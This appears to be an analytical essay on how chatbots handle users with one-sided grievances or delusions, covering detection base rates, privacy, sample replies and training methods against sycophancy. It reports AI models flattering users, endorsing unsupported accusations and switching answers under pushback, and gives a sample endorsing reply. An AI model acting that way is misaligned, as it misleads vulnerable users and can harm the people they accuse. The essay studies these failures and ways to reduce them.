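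| | Severe | Not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 68,400 | 999,240 | 1,067,640 |
| Not flagged | 7,600 | 98,924,760 | 98,932,360 |
| Total | 76,000 | 99,924,000 | 100,000,000 |

Only 68,400 of the 1,067,640 flags are correct, or about 6%, even though the detector classifies 99% of all conversations correctly. The 76,000 real cases also include grandiose and spiritual beliefs, so a detector for persecution or grievance alone would have fewer real cases to flag, and an even smaller share of its flags would be correct.

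The assumed specificity may be too high. The classifier that Mehta and colleagues used caught 80% of the user messages that most human raters considered delusional, but about a third of its flags were wrong. It flagged 15% of users' messages in the chat logs. If those error rates held throughout the logs, it wrongly flagged nearly 6% of the messages that were not delusional, a specificity of about 94%. At that specificity, only about 1% of the flags in the example would be right. Ordinary chats about recipes and spreadsheets should be easier to classify correctly than the messages of someone in a delusional spiral, so the real specificity could be higher.

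Threats are also hard to detect. Moore and colleagues confirmed 82 of the 133 messages their model had flagged as violent, and 69 of the 81 it had flagged for suicidal thoughts. They had set a strict threshold for both, and all the logs came from people whose chats had gone badly wrong. Real threats are much rarer in a general population, so a larger share of the flags would probably be false.

If a second detector with the same assumed accuracy reviewed the flagged conversations, and its errors were independent of the first's, about 86% of the conversations flagged by both would be flagged correctly. But both detectors would use the same one-sided account, so the second would probably misclassify the same true stories as delusions.

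The same arithmetic applies to the signs that complaint handlers use. In the ombudsman study, 43% of persistent complainants wanted retribution, compared with 11% of controls. Mullen and Lester report that Australian agencies put unusually persistent complainants at a fraction of 1% of the total. If the true share is 0.5%, then 10,000 complainants include 50 persistent ones, of whom about 22 want retribution, and 9,950 others, of whom about 1,095 do. A complainant who wants retribution therefore has about a 2% chance of being unusually persistent. The NSW Ombudsman estimates that unreasonable conduct, a broader category, is an issue in 3–5% of cases. At 4%, the chance would be about 14%. Several signs together would raise it further, but by less than if the signs were independent, because someone who writes fifty letters will also tend to contact more agencies.

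### Privacy and discrimination

A detector that followed a complaint for months would catch changes that aren't visible in a single chat, but the company would have to keep a record of each user's quarrels and apparent state of mind. Protecting users' privacy therefore limits what a company can learn about how a grievance develops. Sharma and colleagues looked only at single conversations because of privacy restrictions.

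The Zurich system handles this conflict fairly openly. An official who is worried about someone can first discuss the case with the police anonymously, and shares sensitive personal data only if the case seems to need a closer look. The police then normally tell the person about their concern and offer to talk. This is voluntary unless a prosecutor has made it a condition in a criminal case. Guldimann and colleagues report that more than 80% of those approached agree to at least one conversation. Some say that somebody is finally really listening to them.

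If a company secretly scored chatbot users' messages for paranoia, a user who feared that someone was monitoring him would be partly right, and finding out could do more to convince him than any flattering reply. Telling users about the scoring would avoid the deception, but it might also drive away suspicious people who would have benefited from a calmer answer.

Wrong flags would probably affect some groups more than others. The NSW Ombudsman cautions that some cultural groups' normal ways of communicating may appear repetitive, aggressive or argumentative to staff, and that a disability can affect behaviour. In the ombudsman study, 72% of the persistent complainants were men, although men made up about half of the offices' clients. A detector trained on such cases might flag men too readily and miss women. In the 1960s, doctors at a state hospital in Ionia, Michigan, disproportionately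 diagnosed Black Americans with schizophrenia because of their support for civil rights. A model trained on past diagnoses could reproduce this political bias along with the sound judgements.

### What a flag can justify

With about 15 wrong flags for every right one, responding to a flag makes sense only if the benefit to the one person flagged correctly outweighs the combined harm to the 15 flagged wrongly. Changing the assistant's reply can meet that standard, because a wrongly flagged user loses little if the assistant asks what reason the company gave or avoids declaring the manager guilty. She still gets help with her letter, and the question may improve it.

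A flag can't justify a diagnosis, because a detector can't examine anyone and the studies that Pinzón-Espinosa and colleagues reviewed differ on whether querulous conviction is an illness. A flag also can't justify refusing to help. Refusal would leave whistle-blowers and abuse victims without a letter they need, and a querulous user would probably come to see the company as another enemy, much as Doe's former boyfriend did when OpenAI closed his account.

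Reporting a user to the police or an employer would be worse still, because a mistake could get someone fired or put an abuse victim in danger. An explicit threat against a named person is different, since the worry then comes from what the user wrote, not a guess about his state of mind. Even so, a person should read the threat in context before the company reports anyone, because 51 of the 133 messages flagged as violent in Moore and colleagues' logs turned out not to be violent. Doe's notice to OpenAI also deserved more weight than any score, because it came from someone outside the chat who could describe what the user was doing.

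## Training and product changes that could reduce the harm

Most warning flags would be wrong, so the safest changes are those that do little harm to people with justified complaints. An assistant that responded well whenever it heard only one side of a dispute would not need to identify querulous users first.

### Three replies to one message

Suppose the employee who lost the promotion writes: "The team met without me again. First the promotion, now this. He's punishing me for the overtime complaint, isn't he? I'm writing to the board tonight."

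An endorsing reply might be: "Yes, this is textbook retaliation. He's freezing you out because you spoke up, and the board should hear about it tonight. Here's a draft."

An assistant might dismiss the user's concern by replying, "Managers have better things to do than punish people over overtime. Meetings get moved all the time, so I'd let this go."

A better reply would be longer: "It must hurt to be left out again so soon after losing the promotion. You know that the meeting happened without you and that someone else got the job. He may have done both to punish you, but that's still a guess. What do you think he'd say if HR asked him? Would anything change your mind, such as the other candidate's experience? An accusation to the board would be hard to take back. Legal deadlines for retaliation claims can be short, though, so I'd find out yours this week. If you like, I'll help you ask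 for the reasons in writing."

The first two replies give opposite explanations of the manager's conduct, but neither is based on any knowledge of it. If he is retaliating, the dismissive reply could lead her to lose a valid claim. The third reply leaves open whether he is retaliating and still gives her something to do. It mentions the deadline because someone with a valid claim can lose it by following advice to calm down and wait.

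Clinicians who treat delusions try to avoid either endorsing or dismissing them. In cognitive therapy for psychosis, the therapist takes the distress seriously, asks how the person reached the belief, and looks at other explanations with them. Flat contradiction often fails, as Lester found with querulous people, partly because the person has already heard it from relatives and officials and has answers ready. A blunt chatbot may also soon seem like an enemy to someone who sees everybody outside the cause that way.

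Mullen and Lester give the clinical advice that applies most closely to grievance. They recommend talking about what the person is losing through the pursuit and leaving aside who was right. The third reply does a little of this when it mentions the risk of writing to the board. But Mullen and Lester also prescribed medication, so their results don't show what conversation alone can do. They also had months with each patient, whereas an assistant may have only one message to work with. Apparently nobody has tested a reply like the third on people with an entrenched grievance.

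Asking what would change her mind is probably most useful early on. In the first week, the question may remind her that she hasn't yet asked for the company's reasons, but after three years of lawsuits it may sound like a trap. Asking every evening will also seem like lecturing, so once she has answered, the assistant should build on her answer in later replies.

Separating fact from inference should lead to a different reply when the evidence is different. If she pastes in a threatening email from her manager, the assistant should tell her plainly that the email supports her claim. The approach protects a real victim only if the assistant gives the facts their full weight.

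### What the companies ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how their models should behave. OpenAI announced a revision of its document on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The revision is organised around five values, including honesty, human agency and faithfulness to what people intend. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses the text in training.

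Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, under OpenAI's revised spec, the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. Claude's constitution likewise says Claude should not be sycophantic or cultivate reliance for its own sake.

The spec lets the model take a side when a user asks it to. This is harmless in a debate about city planning. But a user who asks "isn't he?" about someone else is also asking the model to take a side, when it has only the user's account. Anthropic is more specific about this situation, writing in its study of personal guidance that Claude should not give "excessively confident verdicts" on a one-sided account, such as agreeing that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. In August 2026, OpenAI also clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to Releasebot's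 *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

In the October 2025 edition of its spec, OpenAI (2025) asks the model to respond to delusions by acknowledging the user's feelings without reinforcing beliefs that have no basis. This distinction between validation and endorsement is easier to apply to a man who thinks his television is sending him messages than to an employee with a plausible suspicion.

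Both companies also want to protect people's freedom to decide for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the spec's example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility, but it should not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as the user's decision. So if the employee still wants to write to the board, the assistant should help her, which it can do without endorsing her theory. For instance, it could draft "I lost the promotion six weeks after my complaint, and I am concerned that the two are connected". That sentence contains only what she knows and what she fears, and it would probably serve her better if the board later asked for proof.

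Mowshowitz describes the spec as principles and rules for action, and Claude's constitution as more concerned with character. He complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email seems to be one of these examples, since few people would object to advice to sleep on it. A harder case would be a complainant whose original claim was sound but whose fourth appeal is hopeless. A simple rule against agreeing with false claims would not determine how much help to give him.

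Users can also change many of the spec's defaults. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI let a user's history override the weakest rules even without an explicit request. This could be read to mean that three months of angry messages count as a preference for angry replies.

Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the spec, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) advises readers to check how the models behave in actual use. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released tests of how well models follow the spec, but seven months before the revision.

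### Correcting what raters reward

Developers can train models to follow such documents in several ways. The published tests of these methods differ in how closely they resemble a dispute.

| Method | What goes in | What the training changes | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected preference data | Pairs of replies with the better one marked | Makes the better reply more likely | Factual questions |
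| Synthetic examples | Invented conversations with suitable replies | Teaches a pattern of response | Opinions and sums; later, relationship advice |
| Consistency training | One question with and without the user's opinion | Makes the two answers match | Factual questions |
| Whole-conversation rewards | Long chats with a simulated user | Favours replies that turn out well later | Apparently not disputes |
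| Persona directions | Internal activity linked to flattery | Weakens that activity, or stops it growing | Sycophancy in general |

The most direct correction is to change the preferences used in training. In the earlier invented example, raters chose the agreeing reply 73% of the time, and training raised the assistant's share of agreeing replies from 40% to 64%. If raters instead chose the reply that asks questions 73% of the time, training would lower that share from 40% to about 20%, by the same calculation.

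A cruder correction is to subtract a point from the score of every reply that agrees with the user, but this could hurt real victims. Suppose an assistant endorses 80% of well-supported accusations and 40% of unsupported ones. At the same training strength, the penalty would reduce those figures to about 60% and 20%. If 70 of every 100 accusations were well supported, it would prevent six unwarranted endorsements but also 14 warranted ones. The 70% figure is invented, but the example shows why raters need to judge whether agreement fits the evidence, which is hard to do from one person's account.

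Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested a version of preference correction. They asked a model a factual question without any hint of the user's opinion and marked that answer as the better one. They then asked again, adding that the user preferred a wrong answer, and marked the new reply as the worse one. They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the first kind of reply more likely relative to the second. This was extremely effective on the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, but performed worst of the methods they compared on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the largest commercial model in the test. Success on a small model may therefore be weak evidence that the method would work on the assistants most people use.

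### Synthetic examples

Synthetic examples are invented conversations that developers use to train models. In early work, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) used simple examples to teach models not to repeat a user's opinion on questions with no correct answer and not to accept wrong sums. *Firm or Fickle?* (2025) lists other early approaches, including better preference models and debate between models.

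The 2023 method worked best when the researchers first removed claims that the model couldn't correctly classify as true or false. This filter suits arithmetic, but it would remove almost every question about a manager's motives. To handle grievances, the model has to learn how to answer when it can't determine who is right.

In 2026, Anthropic worked on a problem closer to this one. Its researchers identified ways people push back when they want Claude to agree with them, such as criticising its first assessment, and used these to invent requests for relationship advice. Claude wrote two replies to each request, and another copy of Claude graded how well each reply followed Claude's constitution.

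Anthropic tested the new model on real conversations that people had shared through its feedback buttons and in which earlier models had been sycophantic. It gave the new model part of each conversation as if the new model had written the earlier replies itself. On this difficult test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in relationship conversations half as often as Opus 4.6. Rates also fell in the other areas of personal advice, although the new training examples covered only relationships.

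In one conversation, a user asked whether some text messages were anxious and clingy. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, switched back and forth between answers when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. A good answer to the employee would likewise separate what her manager did from her fears about it.

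This is the best evidence here that training can improve an assistant's handling of one-sided quarrels. However, Anthropic changed many things between the two models and doesn't claim that the new examples caused the improvement. If many of the chosen conversations were failures by Opus 4.6 in particular, the selection would also exaggerate the improvement. And because Claude models graded replies in both the training and the study, an error they shared could go unnoticed. For example, if the graders mistook hedging for fairness, they would give good marks to a model that hedged when talking to real victims.

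### Training for consistent answers

Consistency training, the main subject of Irpan and colleagues' paper, aims to stop irrelevant details in a question from changing the answer. The simpler version has three steps:

1. The model answers a plain question, such as a multiple-choice sum.
2. The researchers add a line in which the user prefers a wrong answer.
3. They train the model to give its original answer to the altered question.

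The model supplies its own training examples, so the method needs no library of human-written replies that could become outdated. A second version compares the model's internal activity. It trains the model so that the numbers it computes while processing the altered question stay close to those for the plain one. The quantity to minimise is the average of

(activity on the altered question − activity on the plain question)²

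over the part of the text that both questions share.

In a preliminary check, the researchers recorded the model's activity on the plain question and copied it into the model while it processed the altered one. Gemma 2 2B then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. When they copied the activity at only one layer, the figure was 65%. Both training versions also reduced sycophancy in five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, without lowering scores on an ordinary knowledge test. The simpler version slightly raised those scores for two of the larger models.

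These questions all had a correct answer that didn't depend on the user's opinion. In a workplace dispute, the user's account is most of the evidence the assistant has. A developer could write the employee's story in both the first and third person and train the assistant to judge both versions the same way. This might help, because Yuan and colleagues found that models adopted a narrator's framing more often in first-person accounts. But the assistant still wouldn't have the manager's side, and if it had only learned to discount what users say, it might also discount the threatening email.

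*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that a model can learn to follow hints in a question less without learning which hints deserve attention. Nobody seems to have tested consistency training on grievances, where that difference would matter a great deal.

### Rewarding whole conversations

The methods so far mostly improve one reply at a time, but a conversation can go wrong even when no single reply looks terrible. Developers could instead have a model play a complainant over many turns and reward the assistant for how the whole conversation turned out. A pleasant reply on the third turn would then earn less reward if it led to a furious letter on the twentieth.

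Rewarding the assistant whenever the simulated user became less suspicious would teach it to talk people out of true complaints. In a simulation, the developer can decide in advance whether the user's manager retaliated, which is impossible with a real user, and hide this from the assistant. The grader could then penalise the assistant by the square of the difference between the user's final confidence that the manager retaliated and the truth (1 if the manager did, 0 if not).

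Suppose the manager retaliated in half the simulations and the evidence doesn't help to tell which half. A user who ends up 99% sure that he did would earn an average penalty of 0.49, compared with 0.25 for one who stays at 50%, so the assistant would do better to leave the question open. If the user found good evidence, it would do better to let her confidence rise. The penalty would also discourage an assistant from presenting only the true facts that support one side, which a check for invented facts would miss.

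The main weakness is that the simulated user may calm down more readily than a real one. An assistant could earn high rewards with methods that fail on real people, such as repeating a soothing phrase that the simulator responds to. Existing simulations of this kind, such as Shimgekar and colleagues', mostly concern delusions in general, and they have been used to test changes to the assistant's instructions, not to retrain it.

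### Persona directions inside the model

A persona direction is a pattern in a model's internal activity that is associated with a trait such as flattery. To find one, researchers ask the model similar questions, sometimes telling it to flatter and sometimes telling it not to. They average its internal activity under each instruction and subtract one average from the other. Developers can then weaken the pattern while the model writes a reply.

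Developers can also use the direction for flattery during training. In a 2025 method by Chen and colleagues, described by Irpan and colleagues, developers artificially strengthen the flattering pattern while the model trains on material that would otherwise make it more sycophantic. Because the pattern is already present, training does less to build it into the model permanently. The developers then remove the boost. Chen and colleagues reported that this limited unwanted changes in small open models without much loss of general ability.

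The direction represents flattery in general and contains no information about who is right in a particular dispute. Weakening it too much might make an assistant cold, or less willing to agree with someone who has good evidence. No published test seems to show how weakening it affects a user's grievance.

### What the companies have measured

According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to recognise distress more reliably, respond with care and direct people to real-world support. OpenAI reports that replies falling short of its desired behaviour became 65–80% less common.

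This reduction is relative, so if ten in every 1,000 relevant replies fell short before the update, between two and 3.5 would after it. OpenAI also defined the desired behaviour, and it might not count a composed person asking for help with a fifth appeal as distressed. But for delusions, the figure has some outside support, because GPT-5.2, a later model, had the lowest risk score in Nicholls and colleagues' experiment.

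In February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model behind much of the worst evidence, from ChatGPT. It announced no change to its developer interface at the time, so other companies' products could have kept using the model. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 to make its replies shorter and less flattering for people who use ChatGPT without signing in or through its Free and Go plans. The release note gives no figures, and less flattering replies might still endorse what users say just as much.

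For Plus and Pro subscribers, the update changed only the model that ChatGPT switches to once they reach their message limit, not the main GPT-6 model. A user who is already suspicious and has spent an evening describing a plot against him could find that the assistant suddenly sounds less sympathetic, and conclude that the company or his enemies had interfered. A short notice explaining the switch would at least give him the true reason.

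In a post about users' wellbeing, Anthropic also reports testing whether newer models could recover in conversations that older ones had sometimes handled less appropriately. The rate of appropriate replies was 36% for the older Claude Opus 4.1, 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and 91% for Opus 4.5. The test was separate from Anthropic's work on delusions and sycophancy, so these figures don't measure how well the models handle a grievance.

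Both companies have released newer models since these tests. None of the figures measures whether users settled a dispute, kept a friend or stopped filing claims.

### Memory and fresh context

An assistant's memory can carry a one-sided story into every new chat, but turning it off would also remove useful information. If an employee said in her first week of chats that she had missed two deadlines, an assistant with memory could bring this up when she later claims that nobody has ever criticised her work.

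A more limited change would be to control how the assistant writes its notes about users. For example, it could record that a user believes her manager is retaliating, that the company hasn't given its reasons, and that she originally wanted a transfer. If she later asks for help getting three people dismissed, the assistant could ask whether she still wants the transfer. It should also record evidence in her favour, or it might keep doubting her after she has proved her case.

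The revised Model Spec includes the instruction to "consider context carefully". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that this covers how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Mowshowitz summarises it as saying that the model should use a person's history silently or naturally where possible, without overgeneralising from it.

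When an assistant uses memory to give advice about a dispute, it would be better to tell users which notes affected the reply and let them correct or delete those notes. Otherwise, users may not see how old accusations influenced the new advice. Someone who fears surveillance could also be alarmed if the assistant suddenly reveals that it knows about an argument he described in March. Using memory without mentioning it is convenient for details such as a user's favourite programming language.

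A fresh chat avoids the influence of earlier replies, so the software could occasionally have a second copy of the model assess the dispute from a short, neutral summary, without the hundreds of messages that led up to it. The summary would still come from one side, but the second copy wouldn't be building on its own earlier endorsements. The 2025 spec gives the assistant's previous messages no authority as instructions, but that rule may need support from the software, because such messages were the strongest influence on later ones in the chat logs that Mehta and colleagues studied.

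Very long chats can also lose information without the user knowing. In its 2025 spec, OpenAI explains that ChatGPT shortens conversations that exceed what the model can process, giving priority to the newest and most relevant material. If an employee has been discussing a grievance for three months, the shortened chat might keep last night's accusation against her manager but drop her early remark that he once helped her get a raise. A notice that the assistant can no longer see the beginning would let her supply the missing facts, though she might leave out the ones that favour him.

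Jain and colleagues' results suggest that rewording the instruction to personalise might also help, but nobody seems to have tested different kinds of memory notes on people with an ongoing grievance.

### Breaks and other people

Since August 2025, ChatGPT has suggested breaks during long sessions. A break might help someone who has been awake all night, as the Californian patient had been. It does less for someone whose grievance lasts for years, because they can return the next morning to the same chat, where the assistant will still agree with them.

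A pause may work better between writing a message and sending it. An assistant that can send email could offer to hold an angry message until morning, unless a deadline falls before then. The user should be able to refuse, because a compulsory delay would treat every complainant as unstable and could stop an abuse victim from getting help in time.

Assistants can also encourage people to consult someone else. A friend who knows both the employee and her manager could supply facts that a chatbot doesn't have. In Anthropic's study, 22% of people asking for guidance mentioned having sought other support, including from friends, relatives and professionals, though the rest may have had such support without mentioning it.

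Unless the person mentions suicide, violence or severe distress, the assistant could first suggest someone who can help with the dispute itself, such as a union representative. If it recommends a psychiatrist, an employee who asked about a promotion may reasonably feel insulted, and a man who thinks his family wants to have him committed may decide that the chatbot is working with them. The assistant could bring up lost sleep or money as a separate concern, which would apply whether or not the complaint was justified.

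General warnings, such as the banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested, seem a weak substitute for talking to someone else. An assistant that challenged every user would also be a poor solution, because it would argue with people who have good evidence.

### The rule on legal advice

On 29 October 2025, OpenAI revised its usage policies to prohibit using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. ChatGPT continued to explain the law in general terms. The rule came nine months after Dela Torre asked a federal court to reopen her settlement.

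It's unclear whether the rule would have helped her, because she already had a licensed lawyer and, by Nippon Life's account, dismissed him. An assistant that refused to discuss his letter would have left her with a lawyer she no longer trusted. The assistant would have helped her more by telling her about the one-year deadline and suggesting a second opinion from another lawyer.

Strict enforcement would mostly affect people who have no lawyer to consult. Some users told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not find or afford a professional. A tenant with a sound claim for a $900 deposit could lose useful help, while a determined litigant might get around the rule by using a different chatbot or calling his questions hypothetical. OpenAI could also have trouble separating tailored advice from drafting. For example, a user may supply all the facts and request a motion without ever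 asking whether it is wise to file it.

An assistant could still draft legal filings but show the user the other side's case first. Before writing a motion to reopen a settlement, it could find rulings against people in the same position, explain the strongest argument for denying the motion, and estimate the fees and time involved. This would help a user with new evidence of fraud answer objections before a judge raises them. Someone who already believes that every judge is corrupt would probably treat the rulings as more proof, but a first-time litigant might decide that the motion isn't worth filing.
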